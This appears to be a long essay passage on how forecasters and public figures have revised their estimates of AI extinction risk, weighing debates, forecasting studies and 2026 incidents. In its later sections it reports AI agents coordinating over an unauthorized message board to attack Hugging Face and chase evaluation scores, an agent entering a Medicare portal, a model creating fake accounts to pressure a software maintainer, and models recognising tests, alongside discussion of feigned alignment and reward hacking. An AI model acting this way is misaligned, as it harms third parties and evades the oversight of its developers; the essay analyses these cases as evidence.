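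The groups could describe each other's reasoning well. Worried participants correctly reported that sceptics distrusted long chains of theory and thought killing every human would be extremely hard. Sceptics correctly named the difficulty of alignment and the chance that an AI would seek power as two of the other side's main arguments. The groups might still misunderstand each other at some deeper level, but that is unlikely to be the main cause of a gap this large.

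People in the AI debate are not unusually reluctant to change their minds. In other fields, researchers on opposite sides of a dispute sometimes design a study together, which is called an adversarial collaboration. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of participants said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated. Scholars rarely gave up their original theory.

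### How the study measured a crux

The researchers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The researchers turned the most promising into 33 questions that participants answered in about ten minutes each, and asked them to spend about an hour on each of four others. Most of the questions were about whether an event would happen by 2030.

For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers could then use the averaging rule to calculate the estimate that each person should hold if it didn't happen. In an example from the report, a worried participant is at 25%, gives some reassuring event a 20% chance, and would fall to 6.2% if it occurred. If *x* is their estimate when it doesn't occur:

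0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × *x* = 25%, so *x* = 29.7%

"Value of information" measures how much a person can expect the answer to a question to change their belief. A question about an event that would alarm everyone therefore scores low if hardly anyone thinks the event will happen. The most informative question possible would ask an oracle whether the catastrophe will happen. The example is roughly 5% as informative as that, and at least half of the people in each group had a question that was at least 5–10% as informative as the oracle question.

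"Value of discrimination" measures how much learning the answer to a question should narrow or widen the gap between two people's forecasts. One of the best questions by this measure was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer should reduce a typical pair's gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by about 5%.

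No single question could have had a large effect. As the Forecasting Research Institute says in its summary, if people expected a single answer to bring them together, they would already disagree less. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% also can't expect more than a one in ten chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%. Several surprises together might have a larger effect, but the study didn't measure this.

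Progress in many AI abilities and AI's near-term effects on the economy were weak cruxes, meaning that neither side thought they should change its risk estimate much. The errors that the 2025 results exposed were mostly about these topics. Sceptics said they would respond more to lethal new technologies and to real demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. Worried participants cared more about progress in alignment, and years without AI developing dangerous abilities would have reassured them.

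By that standard, the break-ins of summer 2026 should interest the sceptics more than any benchmark. But Rosenberg and colleagues anticipated that people would interpret the same question differently. Asked about an AI that resists being shut down, someone who already expects dangerous AI will imagine it defying a government, while a sceptic will imagine something that meets the wording of the question but is otherwise harmless. The two can agree on the crux in advance and still disagree about whether it has happened in any sense that matters. Newport and Marks disagree about the break-ins in much this way.

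Another strong crux was whether a participant's peers would change their minds by 2030. The researchers think this is probably because, if that happened, people the participant trusts would have learned something important. It could also be because people want to agree with their friends, and the study couldn't separate the two explanations.

### The disagreement that was left

Both groups thought powerful AI was likely by 2100, and their disagreement was almost entirely about what would happen after that. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant areas, and the median worried participant gave 88%. Dividing each group's final catastrophe estimate by these figures gives a rough risk of catastrophe if such AI exists, which is 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the worried.

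Part of the disagreement is about speed. The worried participants expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this around 2450. The groups gave similar chances, with medians of 40% for the worried and 30% for the sceptics, to a broader set of bad outcomes within the next thousand years, which included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low well-being.

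The two groups also started from different assumptions about the world. Sceptics thought that it usually changes slowly and that people adapt. Worried participants thought about what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and were more willing to trust an argument with several theoretical steps. None of these assumptions comes from observing language models, which supports the prior-conviction thesis equally for both groups.

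The study, later published in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), is better than a survey at showing how people revise their beliefs, because participants wrote down beforehand what would change their minds. Anyone can compare those answers with what the participants say later. But the study involved only 22 people, and the underlying question they disagreed about won't be settled until 2100.

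### Have the forecasters changed their minds?

The institute's panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public began in 2025 and will run for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests they could show which experts update best. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) counts 277 experts in the second survey, including 60 economists and 97 staff at policy research organisations, so the panel covers a wider range of professions than the AI experts in the 2022 tournament.

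The wording of one LEAP question also led to a reporting error. The question asked panelists to predict how the panel itself would later judge AI progress, but the Forecasting Research Institute at first reported the answers as if they were direct probabilities. After readers objected, the institute corrected the report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

The panel may also be underestimating AI. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left, METR had already tested a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model and estimated its limit at 3.1 hours.

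Superforecasters, whose 2022 forecasts about AI were less accurate than the experts', have since changed their views more. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, their average rating of AI's importance by 2040 rose from 7.50 to 7.89, about twice the experts' increase. In the same spring survey, both groups gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If it arrives, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. After the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster had given AGI only a 13% chance by 2070. The definitions differ, and the panel and the tournament didn't have the same membership, but superforecasters' timelines have almost certainly become much shorter.

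It is much less clear how their estimates of the danger have changed. The panel's ninth survey, in May and June 2026, asked about nearly the same catastrophe as the tournament. Even assuming rapid AI progress, the experts put the risk at 10%, below the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave in 2022, before four years of startling progress. This is most likely because the institute asked different experts. The earlier figure came from only 30 people, and the tournament had recruited heavily among effective altruists.

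Superforecasters on the panel expect AI to do serious harm. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that they gave a 70% chance that by 2050 a single AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, compared with the experts' 62% and the public's 35%. Such an event would be far less severe than extinction, and a person could expect several of them and still put the chance of extinction at 0.38%.

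These results don't show whether the people who underestimated AI in 2022 now think extinction is more likely. The institute could find out by asking them the original question again, word for word. If the median superforecaster now said about 1%, shorter timelines would explain the change, because in 2022 they said they would give roughly that figure if AGI were on its way. If they said 5%, they would have to have changed their minds about how dangerous AGI is, and the institute could ask them why.

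## Earlier predictions compared with what happened

The tournament's forecasters had to give a percentage, and usually a deadline, for every prediction. The people who have argued longest about superintelligence mostly made their predictions in essays and on forums, often without either. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos offered one way to judge predictions like these.

Lakatos was reacting to Karl Popper, who held that a theory is scientific only if some observation could prove it wrong. Lakatos thought that good scientists often keep theories that seem to have failed, and are right to. For example, if the Earth goes round the Sun, as Copernicus proposed, the nearest stars should seem to shift a little over the year. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, nobody could detect any shift for nearly three centuries after Copernicus, but astronomers kept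 his theory. By 1838 they had instruments good enough to measure the shift.

Lakatos therefore judged whole research programmes instead of single theories. A programme has a "hard core" of claims that its supporters won't give up, and a "protective belt" of other assumptions that they adjust when a prediction fails. Lakatos (1970), in *Science as Successful Prediction*, called a series of theories progressive if each new version predicts some unexpected fact and some of those predictions come true. He called a programme degenerating if its new versions only explain what has already happened, or if their predictions keep failing.

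A prediction counts as new only if rival programmes and common opinion didn't already imply it. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict when a comet would return, and after his death it came back as predicted. Lakatos's example of degeneration was Marxism. Marxists had predicted that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrialised society, and they explained why it happened in Russia only after the fact.

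Both sides of the AI dispute have something like a hard core. For the worried, it is that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably destroy humanity. For many sceptics, it is that AI is a technology like any other and people will keep it under control. Assumptions about who will build advanced AI, and how quickly it will improve, belong to the protective belt. Lakatos thought a degenerating programme could recover. His test can show whose ideas led them to expect something surprising that then happened, but it can't produce a probability of extinction.

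### Sudden takeoff

In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. MIRI later published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). In the debate, "foom" meant a sudden jump in one AI's intelligence. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later attempt to score the debate, quotes Yudkowsky as expecting a "fast, local increase in capability" at some point in AI's development. By "fast" he meant "weeks or hours rather than years or decades".

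Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to compound interest. If someone spends the interest on a bond, their total earnings grow in a straight line, y = mt. If they reinvest it, the rate of growth is proportional to the total, so dy/dt = my and the total grows exponentially, as e^(mt). An AI that rewrites its own methods of thinking goes further, because it also improves its ability to improve itself. He thought this process would either stall or accelerate explosively, since a smooth rise would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate.

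Hanson thought the first human-level AIs would be software copies of human brains. He also expected progress to depend more on hardware and accumulated knowledge than on one brilliant insight in one place.

No AI has yet made the jump that Yudkowsky described. Language models improved over several years, at several competing companies, with enormous spending on chips and data. That is closer to Hanson's general picture. Yudkowsky's expectation that real AI would come from a small group instead of a large industry looks wrong so far. But nobody has copied a brain into software, the route Hanson expected, and he had also spoken well of CYC, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Large neural networks overtook both approaches. Yudkowsky has since claimed that events supported his views more than Hanson's.

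The years since 2008 don't settle the disagreement between the two men, because Yudkowsky's claim had no date. It applies once an AI can do most of its own research, and gradual progress before then is only weak evidence against it. Yudkowsky kept his core claim and changed the supporting assumptions, which Lakatos called the "protective belt". His 2025 book with Soares places the intelligence explosion later in its scenario and gives the AI goals that come from training instead of being written by hand. These changes made the argument fit language models, but they came after the models did, so they don't count as predictions of them.

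The critical review *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* was written to draw attention to such failed predictions, because newer members of the community tended not to know about them.

### Gold at the olympiad

Paul Christiano took over from Hanson as the main defender of gradual progress. His 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still gave a sudden takeoff about a one in three chance. His definition can be tested, but the economy hasn't yet doubled at either speed.

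In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a near-term event on which their predictions differed, and chose the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano gave about an 8% chance that an AI would be good enough for a gold medal by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold.

Yudkowsky gave the result a probability of at least 16% and Christiano gave it 8%, so someone who had trusted the two men equally should now favour Yudkowsky's view of AI progress by at least 2 to 1, which is a modest change. Yudkowsky's stated minimum was well below 50%, so he may not have expected the result himself. Christiano's mistake was common, since the tournament's experts gave a similar estimate of 8.6% the following year.

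By Lakatos's standard, Yudkowsky's prediction of an early gold medal is one of the worried side's better ones, because he wrote it down, Christiano thought the outcome less likely, and it happened. But Christiano was worried about AI too. The early medal might mean that progress comes in jumps, or only that it was steady but faster than Christiano expected. It has almost no bearing on whether a superintelligence would kill anyone.

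### Understanding and wanting

In a 2007 essay, Yudkowsky imagined a device that grants wishes without understanding them. When you ask it to get your mother out of a burning building, it does so by blowing up the building. He used the example to argue that no short description captures what a person wants.

In October 2023 Matthew Barnett wrote on LessWrong that GPT-4 should change people's minds about this lesson. GPT-4 could tell roughly as well as most people that nobody wants their mother rescued by an explosion. Barnett argued that MIRI's researchers had treated giving a machine a usable description of human values as very hard, and that they should admit this part had turned out easier than they had suggested.

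Yudkowsky and others at MIRI replied that they had never expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people, and that they worried it would understand them but not care. This argument dates back to at least 2013, when a LessWrong post was titled "The genie knows, but doesn't care".

Barnett had anticipated this answer. He argued that developers already had, long before superintelligence, a system they could consult about what people value and perhaps use to train other systems. He did not claim that MIRI had predicted a superintelligence ignorant of human values.

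Both seem to be partly right. The old texts did include the worry about whether an AI would care about human values, but they also discussed at length how hard those values are to specify, a difficulty illustrated by Garfinkel's cleaning robot with its endless list of rules. Anyone whose risk estimate rested partly on that difficulty should have lowered the estimate when GPT-4 came out. How far depends on how much the estimate relied on it, which almost nobody had written down.

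The surviving premise, that a system can understand right and wrong without caring about them, applies to systems that exist now. If it is true, researchers should find models that can explain why an action is wrong and then do it anyway. That would be less likely if good understanding brought good values with it.

### A theory of the ending

Barnett returned to the subject in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), written with two colleagues at Mechanize, a company that wants to automate human work. Their complaint was roughly the one Lakatos made about Marxists. They wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models or how easy it would be to make such capable systems behave in a friendly way, but afterwards said that their theory was compatible with both. They also argued that a theory of how training works cannot be tested in time if it makes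 predictions only about superintelligence.

They compared the book's suspicion of friendly chatbots to suspecting that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. Nobody takes that idea seriously without a specific reason, even though one could argue that most possible motives for sharing cookies aren't generous.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer some evidence in an online supplement to the book. It lists six kinds of bad behavior, including blackmail in a test, cheating on programming tasks, extreme flattery, and an episode in which the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". They say one would expect this behavior if training gives AIs alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that people also blackmail, cheat and flatter, and that Hitler was human. They think the list fits a theory of human drives better, and add that the behavior is rare.

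They also reject the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing that an animal learns during its life, whereas training adjusts every connection in a neural network directly. They think training is more like upbringing. A child raised where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest, for example, will very probably grow up to agree. Like Kraus, they doubt that there is a sharp line between weak AIs and deadly ones. Microsoft would be hard to switch off, but it can't take over the world. They expect AIs to pass through a similar middle stage, in which people can find faults and correct them.

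S.K., a LessWrong user, answered the essay line by line. S.K. wrote that some AI behavior isn't very human, such as the fixation on spirals that a version of ChatGPT developed and encouraged in its users, and that no user had to trick Grok in its episode, because xAI had instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. S.K. also thinks human drives would be little comfort, because people with human drives have committed genocide. S.K. explains the absence of AIs plotting to kill everyone by arguing that no existing model could survive without people, so none has much to gain by trying.

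Other defenders of the classic argument say that a theory about an outcome doesn't have to predict the path to it. Nobody can predict when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but its chance of surviving each minute is ½, so its chance of lasting an hour is (½)⁶⁰, or less than one in a billion billion. Similarly, a chess player can predict that a far stronger program will win, but not which moves it will make, since anyone who could predict those would play as well as the program.

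These examples show that an ending can be easier to predict than the path to it. But physicists know the half-life from watching enormous numbers of atoms decay, and chess programs have beaten people in countless games with fixed rules and a clear outcome. An astronomer who predicts that an asteroid will hit the Earth can also say where it will be next month. A theory of superintelligence that makes no predictions about the path needs support from a well-tested general law, and nobody has such a law for minds more capable than ours.

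A better defence is that the problem affects both sides. If the alarming theory and the reassuring theory predict the same events in every year before superintelligence, nothing that happens in those years supports either of them. Sceptics therefore can't treat safe years as evidence, and both sides are left with their priors. Some defenders also point out that many sceptics used to say that human-level AI wasn't coming and that it would be harmless if it came. Events have weakened the first claim, and the sceptics now complain that nobody can test the second.

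The book's main claim is falsifiable in principle. It will have failed if companies build a superintelligence with current methods and everyone is still alive ten years later. But that test would come too late, so the intermediate predictions are important. If Yudkowsky and Soares count misbehaving chatbots as support for the claim, then by the averaging rule they must count well-behaved ones against it.

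### Pinker's record and Alexander's

In September 2026 Scott Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker, a prominent sceptic, to a public debate about AI. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). He thought such debates reward clever lines over truth, and that bets should be about checkable predictions rather than an audience's vote. He still called most of the doom scenarios "preposterous".

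Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, reviewed Pinker's checkable predictions. By Alexander's account, Pinker had doubted since 2019, around the time of GPT-2, that AI would become much more intelligent than it already was. Their first long exchange was in June 2022. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Aaronson (2022) recalls that Pinker's side was more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while Aaronson and Alexander were more impressed by what it could do. GPT-3 had trouble with questions such as how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and then adds one. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't.

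In 2023 Pinker noted that the models of the time couldn't work out that a person who was alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon. He doubted that the technology would "improve exponentially". GPT-4 could add the trophies, and by the time Alexander wrote his letter, an unreleased OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Pinker was wrong about what AI would be able to do, and Alexander was right.

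Pinker's underlying argument is that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can keep rising until it becomes omniscience. He says any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander replies that mental abilities tend to rise together in people, rats and other animals, and that the AIs that translate best also write the best sonnets. He grants that progress will level off eventually, but sees no good reason to expect this to happen just below human ability.

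Pinker's failed predictions count against his view of intelligence, since he based them on it. The part of his view about experiments has been tested less, because mathematicians can prove a theorem about fluids without doing experiments. An AI trying to invent a weapon or take over an industry might still have to wait for slow results from the physical world.

In 2022 another sceptic, Marcus, estimated in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* that there was a 90% chance AI would need a change of paradigm and an 80% chance it would have to include symbol manipulation, the rule-based handling of symbols found in ordinary programs. Alexander's figures were 60% and 34%. Marcus deserves credit for stating odds, but it is hard to say whose estimates were better, because today's agents routinely write and run ordinary programs, which Marcus could count as symbol manipulation and Alexander as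 a language model using a tool.

People worried about AI have made claims that are just as hard to score. Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Power of Intelligence* listed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, among the things greater intelligence might produce. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. Because the essay gave no date, it looks prescient now, but another fifty years without a proof wouldn't have counted against it.

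One of the biggest surprises of the period was how capable a fairly simple learning method became when companies gave it enough data and computing power. Aaronson, who took Alexander's side in 2022, admitted that he had missed this completely. In a comment reproduced in *No one had predicted GPT-3. How do you update your priors?* (2022), he recalled the inventor Ray Kurzweil's idea that human-level AI would arrive once computers could match the brain's processing power. Aaronson had thought it one of the stupidest ideas he had ever heard, because somebody would still have to discover what to do with that power, which might take centuries. Kurzweil's idea left out the research needed, but it was a better prediction than Aaronson's. It concerned only how capable machines would become, not whether they would be dangerous.

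Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which an AI pretends to share human goals and then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. Pinker quotes its makers as calling 2027 their single most likely year for the AI's arrival, with medians somewhat later. Alexander has put the chance of extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026) quotes Pinker's description of such figures as "moods with decimal points". That may be a fair description of the percentages, but the scenario also includes many claims about what AI will do and when, so readers will be able to check much of it before 2030.

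### Sixty years without an explosion

A different sceptical argument relies on what has not happened. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) lists three things that the argument from Good to Bostrom requires: sustained self-improvement, autonomous strategic awareness, and lethal misalignment that nobody can fix. El Louadi, who teaches management at the University of Tunis, wrote that nobody had observed any of them in the sixty years since Good's paper.

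El Louadi's claim about self-improvement still holds in its strict form, because nobody has shown an AI improving itself over many generations without people. But the claim is less complete than when he made it. He stressed that human researchers had devised every major advance of recent years, but AI now writes most of the leading labs' code and does a growing share of their research.

He also argued that returns were diminishing. Annual spending on AI research rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the yearly gain on the MMLU exam fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But scores on the exam can't exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as models approach full marks, however quickly the models are improving at everything else.

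In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated an attack that nobody had asked for. After that, it was hard to say that nobody had observed strategic awareness, although El Louadi hadn't defined the term precisely. The third item on his list could never have appeared in a survey of the evidence, because if it had happened, nobody would have survived to write the survey.

He is right that the lack of an intelligence explosion should count for something, and he asks readers to be more sceptical that a catastrophe will come soon. But for most of those sixty years no machine could do any AI research, so the theory didn't predict an explosion then. In June 1945 nobody had observed a nuclear explosion either, but physicists had measured chain reactions, and those measurements were a much better guide than the absence of explosions. The equivalent for AI would be small-scale signs of the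 behavior that the classic argument describes.

### What the agents did in 2026

METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, published in August, is the most detailed account of such behavior in a large group of AIs. OpenAI had been testing the agents' skill at computer security. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation was scoring them.

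Sceptics see a security failure. Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, said the same of another incident, in which an OpenAI agent got into a Medicare portal. He called the danger mundane and said the labs' fixation on a coming "machine god" was making it worse. Lehmann (2026), in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, interviewed another sceptic about what the rogue agents did and didn't show. Explaining a breach after it happens doesn't count in a theory's favour under Lakatos's test, but Korman could easily predict that break-ins will stop if the labs adopt ordinary access controls, even as the models become more capable. If that happens, he will have been right about the cause.

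How strongly the attack supports the classic argument depends on how well other explanations account for it. If the classic argument is right, agents with a goal are fairly likely to gather access and get around restrictions. But these agents were caught, which fits the argument less well, since the machine in the "treacherous turn" waits until it can win. A second explanation is that training rewards were flawed. Developers reward agents for high scores, so the agents learn to pursue scores by any means, which closely matches the motive METR found. A third is that models imitate the people and fictional machines they have read about. That could explain the hacking, but it gives less reason to expect the agents to be so interested in the scoring.

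The figures below are invented to show how the comparison works. The last row is for the theory that training reliably gives developers what they want.

| Account | Probability before | Chance of such an attack on this account | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic argument | 20% | 30% | 22% |
| Flawed rewards | 30% | 50% | 55% |
| Imitation of human text | 30% | 20% | 22% |
| Training works as intended | 20% | 2% | 1% |

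On these figures, the attack nearly eliminates the comforting theory but hardly changes the probability of the classic argument, because flawed rewards explain the same events better. Someone who compared only the classic argument with the comforting theory would get a likelihood ratio of 15 and might become very alarmed. This may partly explain why Newport and Marks disagree so much about the ratio.

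The accounts in the table partly overlap. Yudkowsky and Soares also think that training produces bad goals, so an agent that learned to want high scores is an example of their premise as well as of flawed rewards. The accounts differ on what should happen next. The problem was an ordinary engineering fault if better rewards remove it for good, but the classic argument gains support if agents trained with better rewards keep developing new goals that nobody intended. Barnett and colleagues also deserve some credit, because eight months before the attack they had named reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the developers didn't intend, as one of the more plausible future risks.

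The UK AI Security Institute's October report describes a more direct test of whether models act on what they understand. In a July test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. No harm resulted, according to the institute. When researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person unconnected to the test, it attacked just as often. When asked separately about such an attack, the model often answered that it would be harmful.

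This result is close to what MIRI's reply to Barnett implies, a system that understands what people want but isn't motivated to do it. It is some evidence against the idea that the model was only playing a role in what it took to be a game, because the warning should then have reduced the attacks. But the model may not have believed the warning, since a fictional test could easily include the same sentence. Imitation could explain the fake accounts, since human attackers have used them too. A model trained to finish its task by any means might also answer an ethical question correctly and then ignore that answer while working. The institute had also given the model internet access and switched off its safeguards against hacking, so the result can't show how often such attacks would happen in normal use.

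Neither incident tests the argument's later steps, that an AI would want enough power to threaten humanity and would be able to get it.

### How much good behavior counts

Barnett and colleagues think everyday use provides the best available evidence. They say that millions of people use AI for tasks that weren't in its training, often with new tools, and rarely if ever catch it plotting against them. They also argue that models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, found problems and fixed them, without any grand solution to alignment.

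That history counts against the older warnings more than many people worried about AI admit. A reader of *Superintelligence* in 2014 wouldn't have expected a system that can pass professional exams to follow everyday requests so well. Nobody at MIRI seems to have published a probability for that outcome, so the size of the likelihood ratio is a guess, but it should be above one in the sceptics' favor. Each additional year of well-behaved chatbots adds less evidence, because both sides now expect them.

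OpenAI found a clean record in tens of millions of ordinary coding sessions, but S.K.'s point about motive limits what that record can show. An agent fixing a spreadsheet has nothing to gain from a rebellion it would lose, so it would probably behave well whether or not it had a dangerous goal. The record is good evidence about ordinary coding, but much weaker evidence about an agent that could gain something by breaking the rules and expects to get away with it.

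The UK institute also found that newer Claude models attacked less often in its scenario. Both developers who improve their training and Barnett and colleagues would expect this. But the newer models' outputs also stated more often that the models were being tested. Either better values or a better ability to recognise a test would explain the fall in attacks. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare how models behave when they appear to treat a task as a test and when they don't, using tasks where breaking the rules would give them an advantage.

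## People whose estimates can be followed over time

Some people have stated their views on AI risk more than once, so readers can compare their earlier and later statements. In each case it matters whether the person changed their timeline, their estimate of conditional risk, or both.

### Three winners of the same prize

Hinton explained his change of mind in the spring of 2023, soon after he left Google. He told Lazarus in an interview for *The Spectator* that until very recently the benefits of AI had looked great and certain, while "the risks were a long way off and not certain". He also told interviewers that chatbots had made him think computers might learn better than brains do, because many copies of a model can each learn something different and then share it. Watching language models therefore gave him a reason to expect machines to overtake people sooner and by a wider margin.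 He expected trouble afterwards on more general grounds, because he could think of very few cases in which something less intelligent controls something more intelligent.

Hinton's percentages seem to vary more than his opinion does. *The Problem*, an introduction to AI risk from MIRI (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), quotes him as calling a 10% chance of extinction within 20 years a reasonable figure, and as saying in April 2024 that he thought the risk was above 50%. Hinton has explained that the higher figure is his own view and that he usually gives a lower one to allow for the opinions of less worried people, so the gap between the two may not reflect a change of mind.

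Bengio's account is similar. In 2023 he wrote that he had assumed human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, and that after ChatGPT he expected superhuman AI in roughly five to twenty years. He had read a book about the danger by the computer scientist Stuart Russell a few years earlier without taking it to heart. Since ChatGPT changed his mind much more than the book had, his account favors the evidence thesis, at least for his timeline. Neither he nor Hinton seems to have published an extinction-risk estimate before 2023, so nobody can measure how much their estimates changed.

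LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, saw the same chatbots and kept his view. In 2019 he had argued in *Scientific American*, with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, that the urge to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence, so an intelligent machine needn't have it. That is a claim about conditional risk, which ChatGPT didn't test. *Will AI kill everyone?*, a forum post on the three men's positions, uses his co-winners' concern to rebut the idea that researchers agree AI is safe. The rebuttal is sound, but three people are a tiny sample. All three had the same public evidence and very similar expertise, so they probably differ because of what they already assumed about minds.

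### Gowers and the book he had avoided

Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, was still changing his mind about extinction risk from AI when he wrote *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* on October 16 (Gowers, 2026). He wrote that his "anxiety of choice" had until recently been climate change. His objections to claims of extinction risk had been what he calls layer-1 arguments, which occur to people first and already have standard replies.

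He had been avoiding the subject. He wondered how he could look his one-and-a-half-year-old grandson in the face if he came to believe there was, say, a 30% chance that AI would kill everyone within five years and didn't make a big effort to prevent it. He compared his avoidance to never reading Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* after someone told him that nobody could read it without becoming a vegetarian. His earlier dismissal therefore came from an irrelevant influence rather than a judgment on the evidence, as a belief picked up in a reading group might.

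Right after receiving his Fields Medal, Jacob Tsimerman announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. In early September he set up an institute for mathematicians who want to work on the problem, and he asked Gowers to join its advisory panel. Gowers accepted because he didn't know how worried he should be and wanted to find out. He learned details of the attack on Hugging Face that disturbed him. A colleague then gave him *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he finished within 24 hours and found better than he had expected from the reviews.

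Gowers encountered the new evidence at about the same time as a book making much the same argument he had heard before, so it is hard to tell which of them mattered. But in January 2025 he had spent three hours in a recorded conversation, never released, with Yudkowsky, the argument's best-known advocate. His main point then was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us, and that it wasn't at all clear an AI would have any. That conversation left him unworried, while the book affected him much more 21 months later, so something other than the argument had probably changed. It could have been the agents' behavior, what AI had done in mathematics, or only his willingness to listen.

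The objection about wants concerns conditional risk, so Gowers has reopened that part of the question. He gives no percentage and says he is far too uncertain to argue for any particular position.

The physicist Michael Nielsen worked through the arguments three years earlier, before there were swarms of agents to consider. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), he describes setting aside a few weeks to decide what he thought, then needing several months of reading and conversation because the question was much harder than he had expected. If two careful outsiders both find the arguments difficult to dismiss, that is some evidence that the arguments aren't silly, but hardly any evidence about the size of the risk.

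In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman (2026) recalls laughing in 2024 when ChatGPT couldn't count the r's in "strawberry". At the time, he thought young researchers who devoted their careers to rogue AI were wasting their talent. He now trusts them because, in his view, they have been right for over a decade while the critics have repeatedly been wrong.

A good record can justify trusting someone whose arguments are hard to follow. But this record is more mixed than Bregman describes, and its successes are mostly predictions of how capable AI would become, while he also extends that trust to the predictions of catastrophe.

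### Forecasts that moved in both directions

The best-documented revisions concern when powerful AI will arrive. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, used the human brain and other biological systems as guides to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy, and when somebody could afford that much. Her median was about 2050, and two years later she moved it to about 2040. AI was progressing rapidly at the time, but her revision was only partly a response to that progress. One reason for it was that deep learning had kept improving as developers made models larger. Much of the rest came from rethinking her assumptions. For example, she had decided that an AI able to automate AI research would be enough to start the transformation, which is an easier target than she had pictured before.

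Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, has published dated predictions for longer than most. He wrote a blog post in 2021 called *What 2026 Looks Like*, and had meant to continue it all the way to AGI, according to a quotation in Manuel's *AI 2027*, a forum post announcing the scenario of the same name. When the scenario came out in April 2025, his own median estimate for AGI was about 2028. By the end of that year he had moved it to around 2030.

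Kokotajlo then moved his estimate earlier again. His organisation, the AI Futures Project, forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the spring of 2026, three months after publishing a new forecasting model, the organisation reported that his median had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028, and that his colleague Eli's had moved by a similar amount. One reason was data from newly tested models. Another was that METR had released a new version of its measure of how long a task AI can complete, so some of the change came from improved measurement rather than faster AI progress.

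A forecast that moves later as well as earlier is a sign that the forecaster is responding to evidence. But in 2024 Kokotajlo put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70%, and he still gave that figure the following year, when his dates for advanced AI were moving by years. New data have so far changed his timeline much more than his belief about what happens after advanced AI arrives, though there may have been little evidence to change that belief.

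On November 13, 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews many AI researchers, announced that he had shortened his timeline for superintelligence. Earlier that year he would have said it was at least the better part of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He changed his mind largely because AI advanced so quickly in mathematics, which makes this a clear case of a response to evidence.

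### Turner, who became less worried and then gave one in three

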